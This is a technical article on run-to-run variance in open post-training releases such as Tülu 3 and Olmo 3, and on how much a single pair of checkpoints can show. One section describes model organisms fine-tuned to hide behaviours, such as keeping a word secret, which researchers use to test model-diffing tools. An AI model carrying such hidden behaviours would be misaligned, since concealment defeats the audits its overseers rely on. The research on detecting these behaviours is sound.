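# Run-to-run variance in open post-training releases and what a single pair of checkpoints can establish

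## Open post-training releases and the differences they document

Run-to-run variance is the spread of results from training a machine learning model several times by the same procedure. Outsiders rarely see it in large language models because developers usually publish only one finished model. A few open releases also include the model as it stood after each stage of its later training, along with the data and code for that stage. Researchers who build tools for comparing models use the models from before and after a stage as a pair with a known difference, since the training between them is documented. How much they can conclude from one pair depends on how much the second model would vary if that training were repeated.

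### From base model to chat or reasoning model

Developers train a language model in two broad phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. For Olmo 3, one of the two releases discussed here, that meant up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The resulting base model continues text, so it may well follow a user's question with more questions. Post-training, a shorter phase, teaches the model to answer instead. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison et al., 2024) sets out a post-training sequence of three stages, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch et al., 2025) keeps the same order for its chat and reasoning models.

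The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to give high probability to each successive token of those responses. Tülu 3's SFT dataset has about 940,000 prompts on general chat, mathematics, code, safety and other subjects, with responses from people and from stronger models such as GPT-4o. For a reasoning model, the examples also include long written-out reasoning, which the model learns to imitate along with the answer.

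The second stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. The loss rewards the model for raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the model as it stood when the stage began. Both releases use a version that corrects for length. For any response *y*, let *g*(*y*) be the amount by which training has raised its log-probability, per token:

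$$g(y)=\frac{\log p_{\text{new}}(y)-\log p_{\text{start}}(y)}{\text{length of }y}$$

Training then maximises the average, over all pairs, of

$$\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y^{+})-g(y^{-})\,]\big)$$

Here *y*⁺ is the preferred response and *y*⁻ is the rejected one. Given the prompt, the model in training assigns a response probability *p*_new, and the frozen starting model assigns it *p*_start. σ is the logistic function, and β is a constant that sets how strongly training keeps the new model close to the starting one.

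For Tülu 3, GPT-4o rated four responses to each prompt, and the best-rated one became the preferred response. For the Olmo 3 reasoning models, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred response from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model of the same family. They also compared two losses on a development model with an average benchmark score of 70.3. Training it to imitate the preferred responses lowered the score to 64.5, while applying DPO to the pairs instead raised it to 72.9.

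In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the last stage, the model writes its own answers and a checker scores them. The objective rewards answers that pass. In Tülu 3 a correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one nothing, minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

$$\text{reward}=v-\beta D$$

Here *v* is the number of points (10 or 0), and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The constant β sets the weight of the penalty.

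The roughly 30,000 prompts were grade-school and competition mathematics, plus instructions that a program can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. Olmo 3 dropped the drift penalty and built on GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to one prompt and credits each with its reward minus the group's average. It also widened the range of tasks to include code, which test cases check, and open-ended chat, which a language model grades. The term "verifiable" fits the chat tasks only loosely.

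### What Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 publish

Tülu 3 set the format for open post-training releases. According to Lambert and colleagues, when it came out, none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking by user votes, had released its post-training data. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) led both Tülu 3 and Olmo 3. In *Welcome to Open Instruct*, the documentation for its training code, Ai2 dates the Tülu 3 release to 22 November 2024 and the Olmo 3 release to 20 November 2025.

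Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. For each size, Ai2 released the weights after SFT, after DPO and after RLVR, the final stage. It also released the datasets for every stage, the training and evaluation code, a tool for removing test questions from training data, and tables of hyperparameters (settings, such as learning rate and batch size, that developers fix before training).

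Olmo 3 extends this to pretraining, since Ai2 also trained the base models, at 7 and 32 billion parameters, and published the pretraining data. Post-training produced three lines of models. Think models reason at length before answering, Instruct models answer directly, and RL-Zero models are trained with reinforcement learning straight from the base model. The release post, Interconnects' *Olmo 3* (2025), presents the RL-Zero models as controlled experiments for researchers. Ai2's online collection of the files, *Olmo 3 post training*, lists each dataset after the model trained on it. Ai2 also released intermediate post-training weights, labelled by step number.

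The smaller models show how detailed the documentation is. The benchmark in the last column, IFEval, tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check.

| Model and stage | Training data | Main settings | IFEval after the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, SFT | 939,344 prompts | 2 epochs, learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 72.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B, DPO | 271,409 pairs | 1 epoch, learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷, β = 5 | 81.1 |
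| Tülu 3 8B, RLVR | 29,946 prompts | PPO (an older reinforcement learning algorithm), learning rate 3 × 10⁻⁷, β = 0.05 | 82.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think, SFT | 2,268,468 prompts | 2 epochs, learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 77.9 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think, DPO | 150,000 pairs | 1 epoch, learning rate 8 × 10⁻⁸, β = 5 | 75.9 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think, RLVR | about 105,000 prompts | based on GRPO, no drift penalty | 88.2 |

Even documentation this detailed needs checking. Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo 3 Think* lists scores of 45.0, 40.5 and 37.8 on OMEGA, a mathematics benchmark, for the 7B Think model after SFT, DPO and RLVR. The technical report by Ettinger and colleagues lists the same three scores in the opposite order, which makes the decline an improvement. The report is probably right, since the RLVR data included 15,000 OMEGA training problems, so a reader who relied on the card alone would probably get the direction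 of the change wrong.

### Recipe, run, checkpoint and checkpoint pair

A recipe is everything a release documents about how to produce a model: the base model, data, training objective, hyperparameters and number of steps. In February 2025 Ai2 released a second final version of the 8B model, Tülu 3.1, with a different recipe that used GRPO for the last stage.

A run is one execution of a recipe, with its own random seed (the number that fixes the computer's random choices), data order and hardware. Outsiders can also start runs. For example, cbai-eval-awareness' *OLMo-3-32B SFT* repeats the first 100 steps of the 32B Think model's SFT stage.

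A checkpoint is the set of weights saved at some point in a run, and one run can yield many. Olmo 3 Think 32B and Olmo 3.1 Think 32B are checkpoints from the same RLVR run, saved at step 750 and step 2,300, although their names suggest two generations of a model. Between those steps, the score on IFBench, a test of instruction following, rose from 47.6 to 68.1. The number of steps is therefore part of the recipe, like the learning rate.

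A checkpoint pair, finally, is two released checkpoints with a documented training step between them, such as base and SFT, or DPO and RLVR.

### Why people who test model diffing want such pairs

Model diffing methods find and describe how two models differ, most often a model before and after further training. Some methods need only the outputs. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, sent 1,000 real user prompts to both models, had a language model note how each pair of answers differed, and grouped the notes into general hypotheses. *Diff Mining* (2026) uses logits, the raw scores a model gives to every possible next token, to rank the tokens that matter most to the fine-tuned model. Other methods compare the models' internals. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, learn one shared dictionary of internal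 directions for both models and prioritize the directions that changed. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) instead builds the difference from interpretable parts and measures how much of the fine-tuned model's performance the construction recovers.

Testing any of these tools requires two models whose difference is already known, and Kempf and colleagues note that such ground truth is rarely available. Researchers therefore usually create a difference by fine-tuning a model on narrow data until it shows one chosen behaviour. They then check whether the tool finds that behaviour in the fine-tuned model, which they call a model organism. Kassem and colleagues tested their tool on ten model organisms, with behaviours that included treating false facts as true and keeping a word secret.

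One difficulty with planting a behaviour is that it may not be the most visible thing that changed. Kempf and colleagues compared two methods on a model with a hidden assumption that its user is female. Neither method found the assumption, but both reported shorter, poorer answers, which were real side effects of the fine-tuning. In a second model, fine-tuned to give risky financial advice, both methods found the bad advice, but only one reported that answers had shrunk from an average of 496 tokens to 68. If the answer key lists only the planted behaviour, correctly reporting another change counts as a miss.

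The other difficulty, more serious for tools that read internals, is that narrow fine-tuning leaves traces that broad post-training might never leave. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 model organisms built on seven models. The experiment ran ordinary web text, unrelated to the planted subject, through each model before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in internal activations over the first five tokens. Those averages alone were enough to reveal the subject. For example, a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking yielded kitchen-related words. An automated investigator with access to these traces identified the general aim of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as investigators that could only chat with the models, and did over 30 times better on specific details. The paper attributes the traces to overfitting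 to uniform data, and mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning set removed most of the effect. A tool can therefore do well on model organisms by detecting these traces, and the paper warns against treating such models as realistic stand-ins for chat training.

The differences between paired Tülu 3 or Olmo 3 checkpoints are neither planted nor narrow. They arose from ordinary post-training on data covering many subjects, and the releases document their cause down to the individual prompt. However, the differences can't be summed up in one line, and a release doesn't list every behavioural change. It documents only what went into a stage and how a set of benchmark scores moved. If a tool reports that the later model uses more tables, a tester can search the training data for tables, but no one has confirmed the finding in advance. The documented score changes are the closest thing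 to an answer key, so it matters exactly what they describe.

### Checkpoint difference and recipe effect

Olmo 3 7B Think improved at instruction following between its DPO and RLVR checkpoints, with its IFEval score rising 12.3 points, from 75.9 to 88.2. The likely cause is that, on about 30,000 prompts, RLVR rewarded the model for obeying checkable constraints, some of them drawn from IFEval's own list of constraint types.

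Two different claims can rest on those numbers. The first is that the later of the two published checkpoints follows instructions better than the earlier one. This is a checkpoint difference: how two particular released checkpoints differ, whatever a rerun would have given. Anyone can download both and test them. The second claim is that this RLVR recipe improves instruction following by about 12 points. That is a recipe effect, the average difference the recipe makes over many reruns. If *s* is the score, *A* the DPO checkpoint and *B_r* the checkpoint that run *r* produces from it, then

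checkpoint difference = *s*(*B*₁) − *s*(*A*)

recipe effect = average over *r* of *s*(*B_r*) − *s*(*A*)

The published pair supplies only the first line. (The second also depends on how much one repeats: rerunning SFT and DPO as well would make *A* vary along with *B*.)

When Ettinger and colleagues applied 1,000 steps of RLVR to the SFT checkpoint, skipping DPO, IFEval also rose, from 77.9 to 82.8. Gains from two starting points make it hard to believe that the recipe does nothing for instruction following, but they are much weaker evidence on whether 12 points is a typical gain or a lucky one. In Tülu 3 8B, the corresponding step from DPO to RLVR raised IFEval from 81.1 to 82.4. This 1.3-point gain accurately describes the difference between the two released checkpoints' scores, but it leaves open to doubt even whether the recipe generally raises IFEval.

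Ai2 documented the recipes with unusual care. But the released checkpoints come from particular runs, which the developers picked from several candidates, and another run of the same recipe would have produced different weights. A tester who treats a documented difference between checkpoints as ground truth needs to know how much that difference would have changed in another run.

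## What can change when the same recipe is run again

Two runs of the same recipe end with different weights because training uses random numbers and because GPUs don't always perform the operations in a calculation in the same order. SFT and DPO have few sources of randomness, while RLVR has many more because the model generates its own training data.

### Data order, dropout and adapter weights

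At the start of SFT, the training program shuffles the examples and divides them into batches. It updates the weights after each batch, and each update starts from the weights the previous one produced, so a different order takes the weights along a different path. The learning rate usually falls towards the end of a run, so an example's influence also depends on when it appears. DPO shuffles its preference pairs in the same way. The pairs come with the release, so a rerun doesn't collect or rate new responses.

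Some recipes also use dropout, which switches off a random fraction of the network's internal values at each training step. Two runs that switch off different values compute different updates from the same batch. Developers of large language models often set dropout to zero, which removes this source of variance.

LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, brings in random starting values. It replaces a weight matrix *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* is tall and narrow and *A* is short and wide. Training usually starts with *B* at zero and *A* full of random numbers. The product *BA* is then zero, so every run starts out as exactly the same model, but the first update already differs. If *G* is the gradient for the full matrix and η the learning rate, one step of plain gradient descent changes the weights by

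$$-\eta G \ \text{ in full fine-tuning}, \qquad -\eta\, G A^{\top} A \ \text{ in LoRA}$$

In LoRA, the random matrix *A* limits the first weight update to a few directions, and a different seed gives different directions. For Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, Ai2 trained all the weights, starting from the previous checkpoint. A rerun of their SFT or DPO therefore has no random starting values, and the main thing that can still change is the data order.

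In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues tried to separate the effects of initialization and data order. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model with 340 million parameters, to classify sentences. Each task needed a new final layer with 2,048 random weights, about 0.0006% of the model. They used one seed to set these weights and another to set the data order. They ran every combination of 25 seeds of each kind on three small tasks and 15 of each kind on a larger one, for 2,100 runs in total.

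On one small task, recognizing paraphrases, scores on a scale from 0 to 1 had a standard deviation of 0.061 across all runs. It averaged 0.058 among runs with the same initialization and 0.059 among runs with the same data order. Dodge and colleagues concluded that initialization and data order contribute about equally. These figures also imply that fixing the seed for either one removed no more than about a tenth of the variance, so most of the spread came from the particular combination of the two or from something neither seed controlled. Part of the spread came from runs that failed, doing little better than always guessing the most common label.

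Those sizes don't apply to current post-training, which uses far more data and often adds no randomly initialized layer. They are still a reason not to expect that fixing one seed will remove a predictable share of the noise.

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) later separated the same two sources in pretraining by training ten 1-billion-parameter models that differed in initialization and ten that differed in data order. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between these runs also tended to vary more between the last checkpoints of a single run (*R*² was 0.82 for initialization and 0.86 for data order). The variation between checkpoints therefore indicates which benchmarks are noisy, and measuring it requires no extra training, but the correlation doesn't show that it is as large as the variation between runs.

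### Sampled answers and timing in RLVR

The outcome of RLVR depends partly on which answers the model happens to sample. Suppose a model solves a problem 10% of the time and GRPO samples a group of eight answers. With probability 0.9⁸, or 43%, all eight fail. Every reward then equals the group average, and the group contributes nothing to the update. In another 38% of cases, exactly one answer passes, and training makes that answer's whole chain of reasoning more likely, including any poor steps. A second run may sample a different correct answer and reinforce different reasoning. Because the updated model generates the answers for the next step, these early differences also change later training data.

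Olmo 3's system discards groups of answers whose rewards are all equal and keeps sampling until the batch is full, so chance affects which prompts enter a batch as well as which answers do.

The published list of prompts also depends on random sampling. For the 7B Think model, Ettinger and colleagues generated eight answers to each prompt from the starting checkpoint and removed every prompt with a pass rate above 62.5%, meaning six or more correct answers. A prompt that the model solves 60% of the time would have had about a 32% chance of removal. Anyone who reruns the recipe with the published data reuses the result of that filtering.

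Timing also causes variation, without involving random numbers. In Olmo 3's system, one set of machines (the actors) writes answers while another (the learner) updates the weights. Prompts reach the actors through one queue, and finished answers return through another. Answers average 14,628 tokens but can run to about 32,000, so an actor starts a new answer as soon as an old one finishes, without waiting for the rest. If a machine or network link runs slightly slower, an answer arrives later and may join a different batch. It is common to train on whichever answers have finished when a batch is needed. The post-training system in *Miles v0.1* (2026) also does this, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same arrangement for asynchronous training in general.

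Actors also receive new weights while generating answers. Ettinger and colleagues replace an actor's weights without pausing it or clearing its cache of earlier calculations. A long answer can begin under one version of the model and end under another, with later tokens still drawing on calculations made with the old weights. These in-flight updates made generation up to four times faster without hurting accuracy, but where the switch falls in an answer depends on timing. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), another technical report on a large RL run, describes the same technique in a system that discards any answer spanning too many versions of the model, so timing can also affect whether an answer is used in training.

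The published Olmo 3 7B Think model was trained on an earlier version of the system, which had no in-flight updates. Ai2 later repeated that run on the newer system and got similar performance in 6 days instead of about 15.

The reward for the same answer can also vary between runs. Qwen3 32B, the language model that grades Olmo 3's chat answers, may give the same answer a different grade. Some of the test cases for code penalize slow programs, so a borderline program could plausibly pass in one run and fail in another, depending on how busy the machine is.

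### Why the same seed can give different weights

Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. BF16, a 16-bit format common in training, makes this easy to see. Between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers, and it rounds 257 down to 256:

$$(256+1)+1 = 256, \qquad 256+(1+1) = 258$$

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives similar examples for BF16 and the 32-bit format FP32. The gaps between numbers are 65,536 times smaller in FP32, but the order of addition can still change the result.

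A GPU splits a long sum among many threads and combines the parts. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on a Chinese model, nondeterminism in training often comes from operations in which each thread adds its part as soon as it is ready. The order of addition depends on which thread finishes first. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) lists automatic tuning among the causes that deep learning software adds. The software chooses an algorithm for the user, and the choice can change from run to run.

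Using a different type of GPU changes the arithmetic further. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that Nvidia's libraries choose routines partly by chip type, and that the matrix units of successive chip generations handle intermediate results differently. In *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), identical requests to one finished 1.7-billion-parameter model on two types of GPU produced different output tokens in about 58% of calls. Accuracy changed by at most 0.010, which a user would hardly notice, but an RLVR run would have trained on those different tokens.

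Training can amplify such differences, because each update builds on the weights from the last one. *Reproducible by Seed?* cites a study by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single bit of the initial parameters led to vastly different final models. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that two post-training runs with the same base model, seed and division of work between GPUs ended with different weights. The same paper describes an attempt to reproduce one of Ai2's small pretraining runs with the original seed but another type of GPU. The result differed from Ai2's model by roughly as much as it differed from a second attempt on the new hardware. In that case, at least, changing the GPU type added little to the noise from running the training again.

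In RLVR the amplification can be abrupt. When two candidate tokens are nearly tied, a difference in the last digit can change which one the model writes, and the rest of the answer follows from that token. Actors are especially prone to this because the rounding for one answer can depend on the other requests the GPU is handling at the same time. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab found in September 2025 that this dependence on batch size is the main reason a model can answer the same prompt differently even when it always takes its most probable token.

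The actors and the learner also run different software, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens even with the same weights. Olmo 3's system compensates by weighting each token by the ratio of the two probabilities, up to a cap. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a GRPO run in BF16 that collapsed with standard software but stayed stable when the learner's arithmetic matched the actors' exactly.

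Engineers can remove much of this nondeterminism, and the resulting slowdown is shrinking. The basic version of Thinking Machines Lab's fix reduced throughput by about 61.5%. Xin and colleagues' system takes only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as standard settings, and it reproduces seeded RL answers bit for bit even when the other requests in the batch change. To repeat an asynchronous run exactly, a developer would also have to reproduce which answers entered each batch and when each actor received new weights.

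Repeating a run exactly helps with debugging but doesn't measure training variance. A deterministic system produces the same checkpoint every time, and that checkpoint is still only one of those the recipe could have produced.

### What a seed setting controls

Training libraries usually accept a single seed, but what that seed controls depends on the library and the script that calls it. In *WinDOM*, Li Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) document their seeds unusually fully. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model to click on the right part of a screen, first by imitation and then with GRPO, and ran the GRPO stage with the seeds 42, 123 and 2024. They used TRL, a popular Hugging Face library, whose seed argument resets the random number generators of Python, NumPy and PyTorch, which sets the order of the prompts, and also seeds the sampling of answers. Their script also used the same seed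 to pick 8,000 training prompts from a pool of 45,095.

Two independent draws of 8,000 from such a pool share only about 1,400 prompts on average, so the three runs trained mostly on different data. If the recipe is "8,000 random prompts", the spread is all training variance, but if it is one particular list, as it is for Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, part of the spread comes from changing the recipe.

All three GRPO runs started from a byte-identical checkpoint, so the seed had no effect on the imitation stage. It also did not control GPU rounding. Li Chen and colleagues attribute the whole spread to what the seed controls, but they would have needed two runs with the same seed to rule out a contribution from rounding.

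Other projects use "seed" differently, so "three seeds" can describe quite different experiments. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of Greek reasoning models, the seed sets LoRA's *A* matrices and the data order. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, the post-training seed sets only the shuffling of the data and the order in which the program reads it. In *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026), the seed also covers dropout and the split between training and test data, but according to the manual, a rerun may still not reproduce every weight.

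| Source of randomness | Where it occurs | Does the same seed repeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Data order | every stage | yes, though in asynchronous RLVR only for prompts going out |
| Dropout | any stage that uses it | yes |
| Initial adapter matrices | any stage that uses LoRA | yes |
| Sampled answers | RLVR | only if the model's probabilities also match exactly |
| Grades from a language model | RLVR on chat tasks | only if the grader's output is repeatable |
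| Contents of each batch, arrival of new weights | asynchronous RLVR | no |
| Order of additions, choice of GPU routine | every stage | no, unless the software enforces it |

### Training deviation and evaluation error

To judge a published score, a tester needs the combined effect of these sources more than the share of each. A simple model is enough. Let *x* be the score of run *r* on its *k*-th test:

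$$x_{rk}=\mu+t_r+e_{rk}$$

The recipe mean μ is the average score over many reruns. The training deviation *t* is how far this checkpoint lies above or below that mean, and the evaluation error *e* is the part of the score that changes when someone tests the same checkpoint again. Both *t* and *e* average to zero. The model has a single term for training because the BERT experiments suggest that the effects of separate sources of training variation don't simply add together.

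If the training deviation and the evaluation error are independent, their variances add. For a new run tested *n* times, the average score has variance

$$\sigma_t^2+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{n}$$

Evaluating the same checkpoint more times reduces only the evaluation noise, not the variation between training runs. If the standard deviation is 2 points from training and 1 point from a single evaluation, the total standard deviation is 2.24 points with one evaluation and 2.00 points when averaging a hundred.

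For a published pair with a fixed starting checkpoint *A* and a trained checkpoint *B*, the model becomes

observed gain = recipe effect + *t*_B + *e*_B − *e*_A

Testing both checkpoints many times removes the last two terms and leaves the checkpoint difference, which is the recipe effect plus one unknown training deviation. Only more training runs can separate those two. The Greek study began when its researchers noticed that they had been ranking recipes by one run each, in effect assuming that the training deviation is zero.

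### Deviations that pass from stage to stage

A pipeline complicates this, because a DPO run starts from one particular SFT checkpoint and inherits whatever was unusual about it. Let *i* number the SFT runs, *j* the DPO runs that start from each, and *k* the tests:

$$x_{ijk}=\mu+a_i+b_{ij}+e_{ijk}$$

Here *a* is the part of the final deviation that comes from the SFT parent, and *b* is the part that the DPO run adds. An RLVR stage would add a third term for its own contribution. Rerunning the whole pipeline gives a variance of σ_a² + σ_b² + σ_e², whereas rerunning only DPO from one parent gives σ_b² + σ_e².

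Suppose SFT has three equally likely outcomes, DPO has three equally likely outcomes starting from each of those, and testing adds no error.

| SFT parent | Scores after DPO | Average |
|---|---|---|
| First | 72, 73, 74 | 73 |
| Second | 74, 75, 76 | 75 |
| Third | 76, 77, 78 | 77 |

A researcher who has only the third parent and reruns DPO will see scores of 76, 77 and 78, with a variance of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.82. Across all nine outcomes the variance is 3.33 and the standard deviation 1.83, so reseeding DPO alone reveals a fifth of the variance. More DPO runs from this parent will only give a more precise estimate of its average, 77, while the pipeline's true mean is 75.

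How much this matters for the gain from DPO depends on the SFT scores. If the three SFT checkpoints scored 68, 70 and 72, the average gain is 5 points from each, and rerunning DPO from any one of them gives the right answer. If all three scored 70, the average gains are 3, 5 and 7 points. Reruns from a single checkpoint could then be badly misleading, and you couldn't tell from its SFT score.

In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model in three stages to answer trivia questions and to judge whether it knows the answer. Four independent runs of the first two stages reached accuracies between 0.665 and 0.699, with a standard deviation of 0.016. Three runs of the last stage, all starting from the same checkpoint, had a standard deviation of 0.010, but Fu and colleagues point out that this figure doesn't measure the variation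 of the full pipeline.

The shared parent was the most accurate of the four, so the final average of 0.680 may be partly due to luck in the earlier stages. If the last stage passed on all of the earlier deviation, the standard deviation for the whole pipeline would be about √(0.016² + 0.010²) = 0.019, nearly twice the 0.010 for the last stage alone. This estimate is rough because each figure comes from only three or four runs, and it counts evaluation error twice. Running the last stage from the other three parents would show how much of the deviation it passes on.

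## How far a score moves when the same checkpoint is tested again

Evaluation error is easier to measure than training variance, because you only have to test one checkpoint several times. Ettinger and colleagues seem to have done this unintentionally with the finished Olmo 3.1 Think 32B model. They report its score on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, as 57.5 in one table and 56.7 in another. They don't explain the gap, but two separate evaluations could easily differ by that much.

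A score depends on which questions are in the test, which answers the model samples, and settings such as the prompt format and the software that runs the model. Repeating a test with the same questions and settings shows only the effect of the sampled answers.

### Questions and sampled answers

Suppose a model scores 50% on a test of 100 questions. It may solve the same 50 every time, in which case a retest gives the same score. Or it may have an even chance on every question, in which case its score varies between retests with a standard deviation of 5 points. The binomial standard error is 5 points for both models:

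$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Here *p* is the score as a fraction and *n* is the number of questions. Miller (2024) justifies the formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* by treating the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool. A different 100 questions from that pool would have given even the perfectly consistent model a different score.

To separate the two sources, let *p_i* be the checkpoint's chance of answering question *i* correctly, and let *k* be the number of answers it samples per question. The variance of the score is

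$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\operatorname{Var}(p_i)+\frac{\operatorname{mean}\big(p_i(1-p_i)\big)}{k}\right]$$

The first term comes from the choice of questions and the second from sampling answers. With one answer per question, they add up to the binomial formula. Only the second term contributes to evaluation variance, the σ_e² of the earlier model, because a retest uses the same questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that neither repeated evaluations nor a plot of scores during training can reveal the first term.

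GPQA's main set has 448 questions, according to *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* (2025), which runs it with Ai2's evaluation software. The Olmo 3 development scores are also consistent with whole numbers of correct answers out of 448. For a score of 47% on 448 questions, the binomial standard error is 2.4 percentage points.

That figure is too small if the questions come in related groups. For example, the 2,500 questions in MGSM are 250 mathematics problems, each written in ten languages. When Miller accounted for this grouping, the standard error for an Anthropic model rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the standard error tripled.

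### Comparing two checkpoints on the same questions

If two checkpoints take different tests, one may simply get easier questions. If they take the same test, an unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores, and much of the effect cancels in the difference. The variance of the difference is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\operatorname{Var}(p_i^B-p_i^A)+\frac{\operatorname{mean}\big(p_i^A(1-p_i^A)+p_i^B(1-p_i^B)\big)}{k}\right]$$

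If the two checkpoints' *p_i* have equal variance and a correlation of ρ, pairing multiplies the question part of the variance by 1 − ρ, so a correlation of 0.9 removes nine-tenths of it. To measure this reduction, a tester needs the results for each question, because two average scores don't show which questions each checkpoint got right.

Pairing has no effect on the second term, since each checkpoint still samples its own answers. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two typical models that score about 50%, an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem needs a gap of 11 points to reach the usual 5% significance level. Either pairing or averaging over many answers reduces the required gap to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

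Paired comparison should help checkpoint pairs more than most, because one checkpoint descends from the other. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. In the paired comparison, the standard error from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of that from sampling, so more sampling could remove most of the remaining uncertainty.

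### What averaging over *k* answers reduces

Avg@*k* averages the score over *k* sampled answers to each question, which divides the sampling term by *k* and leaves the question term unchanged. In Miller's example, the chances *p_i* are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the question term is 1/12 and the sampling term is 1/6. Two answers per question reduce the total variance by a third, and four reduce it by half. The reduction can't exceed two-thirds, however many answers are sampled.

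Sampling more answers per task stops helping sooner on some tests than on others. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 language-teaching tasks, uses three answers per task. With three answers, differences between tasks already make up 85–92% of the variance, so even unlimited answers per task would shrink the standard error by less than a tenth.

Evaluators sometimes avoid sampling noise by setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always takes its most probable token. Miller advises against this. On a true-or-false test with the same even spread of chances, every *p_i* above one half becomes 1 and every *p_i* below it becomes 0. The sampling term disappears, but the question term triples to 1/4, so the total is the same as for a single sampled answer. The setting also changes the model's behavior. Ettinger and colleagues sample at 0.6 because they found that thinking models quickly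 degenerate at low temperatures.

### Public reasoning models over many seeds

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a popular test of reasoning models, has only 30 problems a year, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) tested nine public models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters with 20 evaluation seeds each. It didn't retrain the models, so the spread in each model's scores is purely evaluation variance.

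Hochlehnert and colleagues describe the standard deviation across seeds as 5 to 15 points. The 15 is probably the gap between the best and worst seeds, since the standard deviation for independent answers to 30 questions can't exceed 9.1 points. In their standardized results for a larger group of models, most standard deviations are between 3 and 7 points on AIME 2024 and usually below 2 on MATH500, which has 500 problems. They recommend at least ten seeds for a test as small as AIME. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the average of ten seeds has a standard error of 1.6 points.

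They then retested models that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning, many of them starting from R1-Distill 1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its larger R1. Each retested model and its starting model also form a checkpoint pair. The table shows some of the gains over R1-Distill, with standard errors calculated from the published spreads over ten seeds.

| Model trained from R1-Distill 1.5B | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on AIME 2025 |
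|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | 0.2 ± 2.4 | −1.0 ± 2.1 |
| STILL-3 | 6.0 ± 2.3 | 1.7 ± 2.6 |
| FastCuRL | 7.6 ± 2.0 | 4.7 ± 2.0 |
| DeepScaleR | 8.3 ± 2.6 | 8.0 ± 2.1 |

Hochlehnert and colleagues could not reproduce the gains of 10–15% that the Open-RS developers had reported on several mathematics tests. They concluded that, of the models trained from R1-Distill 1.5B, only DeepScaleR improved robustly across benchmarks.

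The paper counts STILL-3 among the models with no significant improvement, which is a little harsh. STILL-3's gain on AIME 2024 is 2.6 standard errors, so it probably does better than R1-Distill on those 30 problems. The paper's main chart compares such gains with the spread of R1-Distill's single-seed scores, which is about three times as wide as the standard error of a ten-seed average. But the much smaller gain on AIME 2025 gives little reason to think that STILL-3 is better at competition mathematics in general, which is what most readers of a benchmark want to know.

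### Settings that add noise and settings that shift the score

Even at temperature zero, rounding can change an answer. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four models this way under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. In BF16, the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model's score had a standard deviation across the combinations of 9.15 points on AIME 2024 and about 1 point on MATH500. In FP32, these fell to 0 and 0.12 points.

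With sampling turned on, averaging over several answers per problem removes most of the noise from rounding. Yuan and colleagues tested the same model under six combinations of batch size and number of GPUs. The standard deviation of its average AIME score across the six was 1.7 points with 16 answers per problem and 0.4 points with 64. Ordinary sampling would produce about 1.6 and 0.8 points, based on the spread that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured for this model. Rounding therefore seems to act mostly like another random draw of answers, without favouring higher or lower scores.

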